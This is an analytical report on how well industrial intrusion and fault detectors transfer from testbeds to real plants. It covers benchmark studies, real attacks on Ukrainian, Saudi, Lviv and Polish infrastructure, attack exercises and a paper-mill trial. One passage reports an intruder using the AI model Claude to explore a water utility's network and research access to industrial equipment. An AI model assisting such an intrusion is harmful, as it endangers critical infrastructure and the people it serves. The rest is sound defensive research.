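### Recovering performance with local data

Hakim and colleagues also tested whether a small amount of labelled data from the new network could restore the models' performance. They set aside half of the Gotham sample for adaptation, gave each model 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of that half, and tested on the other half.

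| | F1 unchanged | Best F1 after adaptation | Labelled samples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.170 | 0.638 | 14,805 |
| Recurrent network | about 0.28 | 0.585 | 2,961 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.264 | 0.289 | 14,805 |
| Convolutional network | about 0.19 | no improvement | – |

More data did not always help. The recurrent network scored highest with the 5% sample and fell back to 0.429 with the 25% sample, possibly because the researchers recalculated the weight given to attacks for every sample size. The decision tree did not improve until it received the 25% sample. Its result is hard to compare with those of the neural networks because the researchers retrained the tree on its original data plus the new samples, but trained the networks further on the new samples alone.

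Even the best adapted model scored far below the 0.972 it had reached on its original data. The experiment also lacks an important comparison with a decision tree trained only on the 14,805 Gotham samples. If that tree had also scored 0.638, the original training would have contributed nothing.

A plant would also struggle to get such data. At Gotham's attack share, 2,961 samples include about 300 attack packets and 14,805 include about 1,500, all labelled and from attacks on the new network. An operator with only normal data can't adapt a supervised detector this way, but can train a one-class detector from scratch. In practice, operators therefore need to know how well a method works after refitting.

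### Thirty methods on a distillation plant

The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant with a reactor, a condenser and a separator, is the most common benchmark for monitoring methods in the chemical industry, and researchers have tested fault detection on it for three decades. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 30 methods detected ordinary faults, not attacks, on this simulator and on real equipment, refitting each method for each. Four were simpler techniques such as PCA, and the other 26 were deep neural networks.

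The real data came from a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich, with two columns, a decanter and 34 sensors and actuators. The plant can process five tonnes a year. Operators ran it with water, with a mixture of butanol and water, and with a chemical called OME, which gave three datasets. The faults, some natural and some induced by the researchers, included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operating errors. Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) had published the recordings in *NoBOOM*, as part of a collection that also contains labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

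| | Simulator | Butanol and water | OME | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 of 30 methods | 0.859 | 0.538 | 0.629 | 0.428 |
| Best F1 | 0.911 | 0.624 | 0.718 | 0.531 |
| Average precision over all thresholds | 0.906 | 0.376 | 0.491 | 0.216 |
| Faulty share of test samples | – | 41% | 36% | 25% |
| F1 of flagging everything | – | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

The last row is calculated from the faulty share and scored sample by sample, whereas Hartung and colleagues score overlapping stretches of time, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, the average method on the real plant seems to have done little better than a permanent alarm. On the threshold-free measure, where guessing scores about the same as the faulty share, the average method did worse than guessing on two of the three datasets.

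Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to three differences between the simulator and the plant. Faults in the simulator start abruptly and persist, while real ones such as clogging develop over 10 to 60 minutes. The real plant's controllers compensate for a fault and partly hide it. For example, if a heater weakens, the controller gives it more power, so the temperature stays normal and only the power reading changes. Real sensors are also 5 to 20 times noisier than simulated ones.

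The simulator's scores were less impressive than they looked. An earlier comparison, *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023), found that an untrained network with random weights reached an F1 of 0.9333, the same as seven trained methods. All eight were probably flagging every sample as faulty, which produces that score when seven-eighths of the samples are faulty. The best method reached only 0.970. Much of the apparent drop in scores between simulator and plant may therefore come from the smaller share of faulty samples in the plant's data.

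A deep network had the highest F1 on each real dataset, and Hartung and colleagues take this as evidence that deep networks are better than simpler methods. The advantage is smaller than it seems, because the best of 26 deep networks will tend to beat the best of four simple methods by luck alone. The deep network with the best average F1 over the three datasets reached 0.590, against 0.562 for the best simple method. The simple methods averaged higher on the threshold-free measure than any group of deep networks did.

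### The same attacks on a simulator and a sodium loop

In the distillation study, the simulator and the plant had different faults, so the drop in F1 could have come from the move to a real plant or from the change of faults. F1 also does not measure how well a detector works at a false-alarm rate operators could accept. Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, addressed both problems in October 2026 by staging the same kinds of attack on two processes and measuring detection at a fixed false-alarm budget.

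One process was again the Tennessee Eastman simulator, with 53 signals. The other was a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium, with 143 signals. Blakely trained 11 one-class detectors afresh on each, using the same settings for both. They belong to four families:

- Classical detectors: PCA, a related statistical test called Hotelling's T², isolation forest, and a detector of sudden changes.
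- Neural detectors: an autoencoder and a recurrent network that forecasts the next values.
- Dependency detectors: two that learn which signals normally vary together.
- Causal detectors: three that try to learn which signals influence which others.

Blakely derived nine attack designs, called disturbances, from an analysis of how control of the sodium facility could fail. Each design specifies the instruments it needs by role, such as "a flow to oscillate", rather than by device, so software can apply it to any process with suitable instruments. Seven of the nine worked on both processes.

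The size of each disturbance depends on the signal. For every signal, Blakely defined a permitted range, mostly from past readings, and drew false values from it:

false value = lower limit + width of the range × b

Here b is a random number between 0 and 1, and four severity tiers determine which values are likely. For example, a temperature might average 300 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C and have a permitted range of 280 to 320 °C.

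| Tier | What the attacker knows | Likely false temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | how the readings normally vary | 296 to 304 °C |
| 2 | the physics and how signals are linked | 287 to 313 °C |
| 3 | the same, but willing to go to the limits | close to 280 or 320 °C |
| 4 | nothing | close to 260 or 340 °C |

Tier 1 values are hard to tell from normal operation because Blakely fitted them to it. A simple alarm at 280 and 320 °C can catch values outside the permitted range, but by design it never catches tier 2. Blakely therefore reports detection mainly at tier 2, where a learned detector would add the most. In the main experiments, the software cut tier 4 values back to the permitted range, which made that tier milder than defined.

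A detector that classifies one sample every 30 seconds processes 2,880 samples a day. Blakely set the false-alarm limit at 0.1% of normal samples, or about three a day, before seeing any results. A limit of 1% would allow about 29 a day.

### Detection at three false alarms a day

For six of the seven shared disturbances, the table shows the share of manipulated samples that the best detector in each family flagged at tier 2, first on the simulator and then on the sodium loop. In the seventh, the attacker replays old readings from normal operation, and no detector on either process caught them.

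| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation in flow readings | 1.00 / 0.06 | 0.34 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.04 |
| Small setpoint changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.65 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Linked signals shifted together | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.09 |
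| Sensor precision degraded over time | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.07 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.17 |

Averaged over all seven disturbances, the rate fell from 0.49 to 0.04 for the neural family, from 0.69 to 0.15 for the dependency family and from 0.83 to 0.29 for the causal family. The classical family's rate fell only from 0.86 to 0.72, and the flow oscillation caused the entire drop.

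A detector with a low rate may still flag a disturbance, because these rates are shares of samples, not of attacks. An hour contains 120 samples, so a detector with a rate of 0.10 would flag about twelve during an hour-long disturbance. A detector with a rate of 0.00 would probably flag none.

The classical figures also apply only if the operator has the right detector running for each disturbance. The detector of sudden changes did no better than chance when linked signals on the sodium loop shifted together, because adding a constant to a signal does not affect the differences between its successive samples. When an attack froze sensors, this detector scored the frozen readings as less anomalous than normal ones, which always fluctuate a little. PCA separated the frozen readings from normal ones perfectly. Running several kinds of detector together would cover more attacks, but four detectors,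 each held to this false-alarm limit, could raise up to twelve false alarms a day.

Refitting the threshold on a new process sets the false-alarm rate for that process, so the test does not show whether the old threshold would have stayed within the false-alarm budget. It also does not show whether a detector would stay within the budget the next month, because Blakely set the thresholds on the detectors' training data and the test periods fell within the training period. On new data, the false-alarm rate could exceed 0.1%.

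Blakely also scored a plain limit alarm on the sodium loop. The alarm never went off falsely, but its median detection rate over eight disturbances was zero up to tier 3 and 0.11 at tier 4, even when the values weren't cut back to the permitted range. A disturbance can evidently be called severe without its values leaving that range.

### Limits of the sodium-loop test

Because the comparison covers only two processes, it cannot separate the effect of simulation from the other differences between a chemical plant and a sodium loop. One difference is the number of signals. To save computing time, Blakely limited the causal detectors to between 20 and 30 signals, about half of the simulator's but at most a fifth of the sodium loop's. A detector cannot detect manipulation of a signal it does not receive, so this limit may explain part of the causal detectors' drop in performance.

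The neural networks might have done better if Blakely had tuned their settings instead of using the same ones throughout. Hartung and colleagues, by comparison, gave each method up to 24 hours of tuning and training on each dataset. Two of the detectors, the autoencoder and one of the causal models, also gave quite different results when Blakely retrained them from another random starting point.

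Both processes ran steadily. Blakely's software divided the sodium loop's record into 2,796 segments and classed 96.4% of them as steady operation, with no start-up, shutdown or trouble. Steady operation suits methods such as PCA, which fit one fixed description of normal. Blakely expects neural networks might perform better in plants that often change operating state, but the experiment does not test this.

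The disturbances were also artificial. Blakely wrote false values into recordings, so no controller reacted to them. In a live attack, the controller's reaction can be a clue, as when a false tank level in SWaT kept the pump running. But a controller that compensates can make the first deviation smaller. Blakely leaves open whether a live attack would be easier or harder to detect.

The simulated attacker also did not react to the detector. Hakim and colleagues tested their four small models against a stronger attacker that queries a model repeatedly until it finds a change to the input that reverses the model's classification. On 100 samples from the home dataset, accuracy fell from about 0.95 to 0.06 for two of the neural networks, and to about half for the other two models. The attack changed the models' input features directly, and an intruder might not be able to produce packets with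 those features. Still, Blakely's detection rates apply only to attackers who do not try to evade the detector.

### Why one ranking held and another did not

Detection rates changed greatly between the two processes, but Blakely's detectors ranked in a similar order on both. At the 0.1% budget, Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was 0.65 across ten detectors, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. This excludes one causal model that gave too few distinct scores. About 22% of detector pairs still swapped order between the processes.

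The evidence for this is modest. Blakely averaged a related measure of agreement over five false-alarm budgets and compared it with averages obtained after shuffling the detectors' names. Chance alone would give such close agreement about one time in 41, or about one time in six when only tier 2 is used. Blakely therefore claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one.

Hartung and colleagues found no stable ranking of methods across datasets. Their supplement, *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), lists the F1 rank of all 30 methods on every dataset. LSTM-2S2-P, a recurrent forecasting network, ranked 28th on the simulator, first on both butanol and water, and 28th again on OME. These ranks give the following Spearman correlations.

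| Datasets compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulator and butanol | 0.00 |
| Simulator and water | 0.08 |
| Simulator and OME | 0.45 |
| Butanol and OME, on the same plant | −0.07 |
| OME and water, on the same plant | 0.16 |
| Butanol and water, on the same plant | 0.45 |

Blakely suggests that the distillation rankings changed because each dataset had different faults, whereas the sodium loop and the simulator had the same disturbances. Blakely's data fit this explanation, since rankings agreed less between two disturbances on one process than between the two processes overall. The last three rows of the table also fit it, because the rankings changed even though the equipment stayed the same. However, the chemicals in those rows changed along with the faults.

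Near-ties are another likely cause. On the water data, the methods ranked 10th to 25th all had an F1 between 0.428 and 0.438, so a difference of 0.01 could move a method fifteen places. Blakely's detectors work on very different principles and their scores are further apart, which makes their order more stable. The two studies also ranked by different measures.

A simulator may help narrow down the candidate detectors if the test attacks resemble the ones that matter at the plant, but it cannot predict how much the chosen detector will catch. For example, the neural family's detection rate for sensor drift was 1.00 on the simulator and 0.10 on the sodium loop.

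### Rules moved from HAI to BATADAL

Some detectors use engineering rules instead of learned weights, which might make them easier to move from one system to another. *Detect First, Explain Later* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of a detector built from rules such as "if the valve is open, the flow should rise" and "the change in a tank's level should match its inflow". Each rule produces a score for how badly the readings violate it. The detector takes the worst score over the last 30 readings, tracks how long violations persist, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Without this memory of past violations, it detected no attacks.

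The researchers tested the rules on HAI, a power-generation testbed, and then applied them unchanged to BATADAL, a simulated water network. They reset the alert threshold from 0.60 to 0.25 using normal data from BATADAL, so the detector was partly refitted to the new network.

| | HAI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks detected | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Precision, by time window | 0.63 | 0.13 |
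| False alarms | 20 | 21 |

The HAI shares are averages over five files, and the 20 false alarms are the total for all five (the paper gives the average, four). The detector found a similar share of attacks on both datasets, but on BATADAL about seven of every eight flagged windows were normal. The size of the drop in precision is uncertain because another table in the paper gives a precision of 0.24 for HAI with the same type of detector. That is lower than on any of the five files, so the two tables must come from different settings or runs.

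Kampourakis and colleagues count this as partial transfer and say the rules fit BATADAL's hydraulics less well. They also trained an autoencoder on each dataset's own normal data. On HAI, the autoencoder found every attack but raised 723 false alarms, while the rules raised 20. On BATADAL, it found the same share of attacks as the rules and raised two false alarms, compared with their 21. Reusing the rules on BATADAL therefore required no training there, but a standard method trained on BATADAL's own data did better.

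The 30-reading memory also stayed the same across the two datasets, although HAI has one reading a second and BATADAL has one an hour. The memory therefore covers 30 seconds in HAI and 30 hours in BATADAL. On BATADAL, the first alert came an average of 30 readings, or 30 hours, after an attack began.

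## Incident reports and attack exercises: how real attacks compare with staged ones

The people who stage attacks on a testbed usually run it too. The iTrust team knew which valve fed which tank in SWaT, could alter the messages between the supervisory computer and the PLCs, and noted when each manipulation began and ended. Blakely wrote false values directly into recordings. Staging attacks this way gives exact labels and keeps the equipment safe, but it leaves out how an outside intruder would first break into the company, find the plant's network and learn how the process works. Few public datasets cover that stage.

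Reports on five real attacks between 2015 and 2025 contain enough dated evidence for at least a partial comparison with staged attacks.

### Five attacks on working systems

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) based on interviews with staff, reports that several people operated the breakers remotely, through existing remote-access tools or ordinary control software. The companies believe that the intruders had stolen valid credentials beforehand.

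E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, dates the intruders' first access to more than six months before the outage. All three affected power companies had malware on their computers, but E-ISAC concludes that it did no more than help the intruders get in and slow the recovery. The intruders caused the outage by sending breaker commands through the control system.

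Even the size of this well-studied attack is uncertain. E-ISAC counts at least 27 substations across the three companies but lists 30 at one of them. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015* (2025), from a US government programme led by Idaho National Laboratory, gives more than 50. CISA's team could not independently check the technical evidence.

A year later, on 17 December 2016, intruders cut power to parts of Kyiv and the surrounding region through a transmission substation. This time malware, known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE, sent the commands using standard protocols for grid equipment. In *Anatomy of an attack*, Slowik (2018) reconstructed the earlier steps from logs. The intruders were in the office network by October, and possibly as early as January. They reached the control network on 1 December, and on 12 December they tested a login on more than 100 machines there.

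Slowik notes that the utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power within half an hour. CyOTE's *Industroyer Targeting Ukraine Electric Power Transport Utility (Ukrenergo) 2016* reports that the outage lasted over an hour. The intruders also tried to disable relays that protect grid equipment from damage, but the industrial security company Dragos says this attempt failed.

The third attack, in 2017, was on the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia. It targeted the safety system, a separate set of controllers that shuts the plant down in an emergency. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), the intruders gained access to the office network in May or earlier. On 2 June their malware, Triton, accidentally stopped one safety controller and halted the refinery for a week. Engineers blamed a mechanical failure, and the intruders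 stayed in the network for another two months.

On 4 August, six safety controllers shut the refinery down again, this time for ten days. The attack caused no physical damage. Control-room engineers had noticed nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, E&E News reported in *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (2019). At a second, unnamed site, intruders with the same tools spent nearly a year in the company network before reaching the safety system's engineering workstation, according to the security company Tripwire.

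In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, lost their heating for almost two days in sub-zero temperatures. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) links the attack to FrostyGoop, a program that sends ordinary Modbus commands. MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024) also describes the commands as legitimate. The intruders may have had access to the heating company's network since April 2023.

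On the night of the attack, the intruders replaced the heating controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked the monitoring functions the company used, so the operators lost their view of the system. The intruders then made the controllers report false measurements, which showed cold water as hot, according to SecurityWeek.

The most recent of the five took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national response teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant. At the farms, the intruders damaged the controllers that connect each site to the grid operator. The operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept generating electricity.

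The large plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The intruders tried to erase the data on the organisation's computers, but security software on them blocked the attempt. CERT Polska found suspicious activity there going back to March 2025, though it could not confirm that the same group was responsible throughout.

It took another three months to explain what happened at a smaller heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intruders from a compromised wind farm, through a private mobile network that the grid operator used, to a controller inside the plant. They were in the plant's network by about 18 December and explored it for a week. On 29 December they stopped several PLCs, shutting down a steam turbine and process water treatment. Staff restored the plant quickly enough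 that customers kept their heat and power.

| | Known time from first access to the effect | How the intruders acted on the plant | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT recording, 2015 | none, because the team assumed access | false values in ordinary messages | disturbed levels and flows, for minutes to hours |
| Ukraine, 2015 | more than six months | ordinary breaker commands, sent by hand | power lost for several hours |
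| Ukraine, 2016 | at least six weeks | ordinary breaker commands, sent by malware | power lost for over an hour |
| Triton, 2017 | about four weeks to the first shutdown, three months to the second | malware in the safety controllers | refinery stopped for 7 days, then for 10 |
| FrostyGoop, 2024 | possibly nine months | ordinary Modbus commands and older firmware | heating lost for almost two days |
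| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | three weeks at some sites | damaged firmware and deleted files | none; generation continued |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | 11 days inside the plant's network | ordinary commands that stop a PLC | turbine and water treatment stopped |

### What the staged attacks leave out

The biggest difference between real and staged attacks is time. The intruders were in the smaller Polish plant's network for eleven days before they stopped the turbine. The entire SWaT recording also lasts eleven days, and the first seven contain no attacks.

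Clean training data is harder to collect when intruders have been in a network for a long time. If the heating company in Lviv had recorded a few weeks of normal traffic in the autumn of 2023 to train a one-class detector, the recording might have included the intruders' connections. Ozbek and colleagues showed that such contamination can badly degrade some detectors, although they added samples of active manipulation rather than the quieter traffic of an intruder who is only exploring the network.

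It also makes labelling ambiguous. The attack on the Polish heat plant could be labelled as starting around 18 December, when the intruders first tried to log in to its firewall; at about 5:30 a.m. on 29 December, when they became active that day; or at about 7:00, when the plant's control systems came under attack. An alert on 21 December, when the intruders scanned the network, would be a true positive under the first label and a false positive under the other two.

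The staged attacks are more realistic in their use of well-formed commands. In both Ukrainian blackouts, the intruders opened breakers with commands that operators send routinely. A detector that checks only whether each command is normal would have had no basis for an alert. Detecting the attacks would have required checking the sender, the timing or the number of breakers opened at once.

The stop commands in Poland and the firmware change in Lviv are different because they are legitimate but rare. Graham and colleagues list several simple alerts in Dragos's own product that cover attacks like the one in Lviv, such as alerts for a Modbus command from a device outside the plant or for the first write command a controller receives from the network. Maintenance staff can also trigger these alerts. Contractors were on site at the smaller Polish plant on the day of the attack, and staff there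 first assumed one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake.

In a testbed recording, the data also continue without interruption throughout an attack, whereas real intruders often damage the equipment that supplies the data. Intruders erased workstations and servers in Ukraine in 2015, removed the controllers' monitoring functions in Lviv, and disabled communication equipment in Poland. A detector running on one of the erased servers would have stopped working, and one running elsewhere could have lost its input. The detection scores in the earlier experiments do not account for such failures.

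### Watching the process instead of the intruder

Those who favour process monitoring reply that it does not matter how an intruder got in. Someone who wants to cause physical harm must eventually change something physical, and a detector that measures levels, flows and temperatures can detect that change. On this view, SWaT's lack of data on the break-in is not a serious flaw, because a process detector would not use such data.

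The two Ukrainian blackouts support this argument. In 2015 people sent the commands by hand, and in 2016 malware sent them using different protocols. A network detector trained on the first attack might have missed the second. But in both attacks breakers opened without an operational reason, so a process detector could have detected both in the same way.

The next table lists the earliest dated event that each kind of detector could have recorded if it had been running and receiving the relevant data. Often this was not the case. For example, E-ISAC found no sign that the Ukrainian distributors continuously monitored their control networks.

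| | First chance for a network detector | First chance for a process detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | exploration of the control network, on an unknown date | breakers open |
| Ukraine, 2016 | at the latest 5 days before: login attempts on over 100 machines | breakers open |
| Triton, 2017 | 4 days before the first shutdown: remote login to an engineering workstation | the first shutdown, 2 June |
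| FrostyGoop, 2024 | commands from outside on the night, or possibly the intruders' connections nine months before | readings disappear or contradict one another |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | 21 days before, at some sites: remote access to operators' computers | no change in generation; only the loss of contact |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | about 11 days before: failed logins at the firewall | PLCs and turbine stop |

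In most of these cases a process detector could have reported the damage only as it happened. How much this matters depends on the process. The example tank takes about eleven minutes to overflow, which gives an operator time to close a valve. When a breaker opens, customers lose power immediately, and the operators' screens normally show the open breaker without machine learning.

The process detector's alert would not have revealed the cause either. At Petro Rabigh, everyone knew in June 2017 that the refinery had stopped for an abnormal reason, which they thought was mechanical. A detector that flagged the shutdown would have been right, but the engineers could still have drawn the same conclusion. The smaller Polish plant reported its shutdown only for information, and CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it knew of similar events. In both cases, a record of unusual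 logins from the preceding days would have been more useful than another alert about the turbine or the refinery.

FrostyGoop raises a different problem, because a process detector depends on accurate measurements. A detector that took its temperatures from the manipulated controllers would have received false readings of hot water. It could still have found the attack by comparing those temperatures with readings the intruders did not control, such as those from an independent sensor in a heated building. If intruders can falsify all the readings consistently, such comparisons won't reveal the attack. Blakely's detectors likewise missed every replay of old, normal data.

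Process monitoring has the most difficulty with attacks on equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as a safety controller, which responds to emergencies, or a protective relay, which responds to electrical faults. An intruder could disable either without changing any flow or temperature, and the harm would come later, when the equipment was needed. Triton was noticed because it accidentally triggered the shutdown function of the controllers it had infected. If the malware had worked without errors, the process data might have looked normal until an emergency. The 2016 attempt to disable Ukrainian relays would likewise not have shown up in grid measurements until the next fault.

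The argument also doesn't cover the damaged controllers at the Polish wind and solar farms. The turbines and solar panels kept running, so no process value changed. The grid operator lost its data from the farms, but a failed radio link has the same effect. Because a single site losing contact in a snowstorm is unremarkable, only someone who received data from many sites could have seen that 30 had lost contact at once, which is suspicious.

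The case for process monitoring is therefore strongest for attacks that change a slow process and leave some sensors reliable. Most of the attacks in SWaT are of this kind, so it is a reasonable test of a process detector's main task. But a high score on SWaT does not show how useful a detector would be when the process changes too fast, too late or not at all.

### What hindsight adds to the case for early detection

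The table may make network detectors look better than they would be in practice. Idaho National Laboratory identified 41 observable signs of the Triton attack before the August shutdown and judged that 14 of them were more likely to be noticed. CyOTE counts 846 signs across the whole of the 2016 attack on Kyiv. Analysts compiled these lists when they already knew that an attack had taken place and which machines it involved.

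A detector would have had to distinguish the same signs from all the harmless logins, scans and file transfers of those months. The incident reports do not give the number of harmless events, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from them. In the Polish plant, a detector with Blakely's limit of about three false alarms a day would have raised some 33 between the first failed login and the shutdown, and the staff would have had to recognise the real alerts among them. Some of the signs also appeared when few people were likely to be at work. The intruders scanned the network on a Sunday and connected to three PLCs on Christmas Day.

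Early detection has nevertheless worked. Security software on the large Polish heat plant's computers stopped the attempt to erase them. In Ukraine in 2022, intruders spent at least 51 days in an energy provider's systems and prepared a new version of Industroyer. Defenders stopped the attack before it had its intended effect. According to CyOTE's *Industroyer2 and Wiper Malware Targeting Ukrainian Energy Provider 2022*, it could have cut power to more than two million people. A process detector would have found nothing in either case. The Polish success is evidence for monitoring ordinary computers but not for using a learned detector on industrial traffic.

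These incidents are also a biased sample. Most became known because something stopped working, and an intruder who left without causing damage may never appear in a public report. The surviving evidence is incomplete too. In Poland, the intruders destroyed some logs, and plant staff unintentionally deleted others when they reset the PLCs to restore production. The intruders may therefore have first gained access before the earliest dates investigators could find.

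### Exercises with independent attackers

An exercise can avoid some of these gaps. The organisers record everything, as on a testbed, but people who did not build the detector choose or carry out the attacks.

iTrust has run such contests on SWaT since 2016, first as the SWaT Security Showdown and later as the Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown. Antonioli and colleagues (2017) describe the first one in *Gamifying ICS Security Training and Research*. Six teams from universities and industry trained online and then attacked the real plant, while several academic detectors tried to notice them. Judges awarded the attackers points. Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest on Industrial Control Systems*, cover the first two contests. The defending teams could raise alarms but not intervene, and the organisers scored them on how well they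 detected the attacks.

The contest is a better test of how detectors handle new attacks than the 36 attacks in the SWaT recording, because the attackers did not share the dataset designers' assumptions. But it still takes place in a small plant at an agreed time. The defenders expect attacks, so they have reason to take every alarm seriously, and a contest is too short for attackers to stay quietly in the system for months. Precision measured during a contest would also greatly overstate the precision to expect in a working plant, because attacks take up so much of the contest.

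In 2021, MITRE Engenuity, a foundation of the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, tested commercial products from Armis, Claroty, Dragos, Microsoft and Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry in its *ATT&CK Evaluations for ICS*. The evaluators re-enacted an attack modelled on Triton and recorded which steps each product detected and how much it reported about them. The steps included the intrusion as well as the final manipulation.

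MITRE Engenuity published the results without scores or rankings and did not measure false alarms, so a product that reported every step of the attack might also have reported hundreds of harmless events a day. The suppliers knew in advance that the attack would resemble Triton, which had been public for more than three years. The evaluation could therefore show whether a product detected a known sequence of steps, but not how well it would detect an unfamiliar one.

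Detectors generally score lower when attackers can observe them and adapt, so results against attackers who do not adapt are likely to be too favourable.

### AI and the range of possible attackers

Attacks on industrial equipment used to require rare knowledge. The intruders in Ukraine in 2015 had to learn three different control systems, one for each electricity distributor, and E-ISAC considered their long reconnaissance their greatest strength. Language models can now supply some of that knowledge.

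Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports a case that Dragos investigated. In January 2026 an intruder broke into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. With Claude's help, the intruder identified an industrial gateway and a platform for managing industrial equipment, then researched how to get into it. In the earlier incidents, experienced people seem to have made this move from the office network towards the plant.

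The security specialists Alspach interviewed expect two kinds of change. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security argues that obscurity now protects equipment less. A system with only a dozen installations worldwide was once not worth an attacker's effort, but he says a language model can now study it in three minutes for about three dollars. Doc McConnell of Finite State, who formerly worked at CISA, mainly expects a larger number of ordinary attacks, since many past attacks on OT required no new techniques. These are forecasts, and both men work for companies that sell security products or services.

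*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, describes AI-enabled threats to OT as already real. It is based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure operators, government and security companies. Participants can describe what they have encountered, but their accounts cannot establish how often attackers use AI or how much it helps them.

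If McConnell's forecast is right, intruders will mostly use known methods more often, so a fixed list of test attacks would remain useful. The higher base rate of attacks would also increase the share of alerts that are real, although the detector would be no better. If Wieczorek's forecast is right, more attacks will be designed for one plant and used only once. A list written in 2015 for a laboratory in Singapore would then cover a shrinking share of the attacks a plant might face, and a detector's recall on that list could stay at 92% while its recall on new attacks fell.

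Both could happen at once, and the Monterrey case has elements of each. After an ordinary break-in to one particular utility's office network, the intruder used a general-purpose model to find industrial equipment there. A plant can still use the old attacks to check that a new version of its detector is no worse than the last, but it needs newer ones to estimate how many current attacks the detector would miss.

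## Detectors in working plants: trials, recorded data and operators' accounts

An attack exercise lasts a few days, and everyone involved knows that attacks are coming. To find out how often a detector raises false alarms in ordinary weeks, it has to run in a working plant. Almgren, Aoudi and colleagues (2018), in *The Nuts and Bolts of Deploying Process-Level IDS in Industrial Control Systems*, ran one for 75 days at a paper factory in Sweden. They knew of no earlier documented live experiment of this kind.

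### Seventy-five days in a paper factory

The factory turns pulp into paper on a production line. At the end of the line, a frame with hundreds of sensors measures how much water the paper surface contains, and the control system uses the readings to adjust water valves. The readings travel over the Modbus protocol, and the researchers collected them from a network switch with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

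Their detector, PASAD (Process-Aware Stealthy-Attack Detection), is a one-class detector that monitors the readings of one sensor and needs no model of the machinery. It works in five steps:

1. Take N readings from normal operation and cut them into overlapping windows of L readings. The first window holds readings 1 to L, the next holds readings 2 to L + 1, and so on, which gives N − L + 1 windows.
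2. Find the r directions that best describe these windows, using a standard matrix technique called singular value decomposition. They capture the signal's usual level and cycles and leave out most of the noise.
3. Reduce every window to its r coordinates along these directions. The windows from normal operation form a cluster, and PASAD records its centre, c.
4. For each new reading, take the window x of the latest L readings and compute its squared distance from the centre, D = ‖c − Uᵀx‖², where the columns of U are the r directions.
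5. Raise an alarm when D exceeds a threshold.

If a signal stays close to one value, the most important direction gives nearly equal weight to every reading in the window. With L = 3 and r = 1, D is then three times the squared difference between the window's average and the long-run average. Suppose the paper's water content has a long-run average of 6.0% and the last three readings are 6.0, 6.3 and 6.6. Their average is 6.3, so D is 3 × 0.3², or 0.27. A longer window makes D less sensitive to a single noisy reading, but a lasting shift still raises it. Real signals need more directions, but the calculation still needs few computing resources. PASAD used about 160 KB of memory in the factory.

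Almgren and colleagues trained PASAD on eight days of readings from the factory. They then ran it for 15 days of normal operation and set the threshold slightly above the highest D in that period. PASAD raised no false alarm in the rest of the trial. It also kept working despite several gaps in the data, including one of about 18 hours when the factory stopped for planned maintenance.

Eight days was too short because the signal had a longer cycle, which the researchers noticed only after detection had begun.

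### How much sixty quiet days can prove

Subtracting the 15 days used to set the threshold leaves at most 60 days without a false alarm. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is then 3/60 a day at best, or one every 20 days. Most plants could tolerate that rate for a single signal.

But the machine had more than 1,300 registers, the memory addresses that hold its readings and settings, and PASAD monitored only one. If every register had its own detector with a false-alarm rate at the upper bound, the staff would face 65 false alarms a day. The true rate may be far lower, and detectors on related registers would often raise alarms together. Some sensors use two registers, so there are fewer separate signals than registers. Still, monitoring one register for 60 days is not enough to rule out an unworkable rate for the whole machine.

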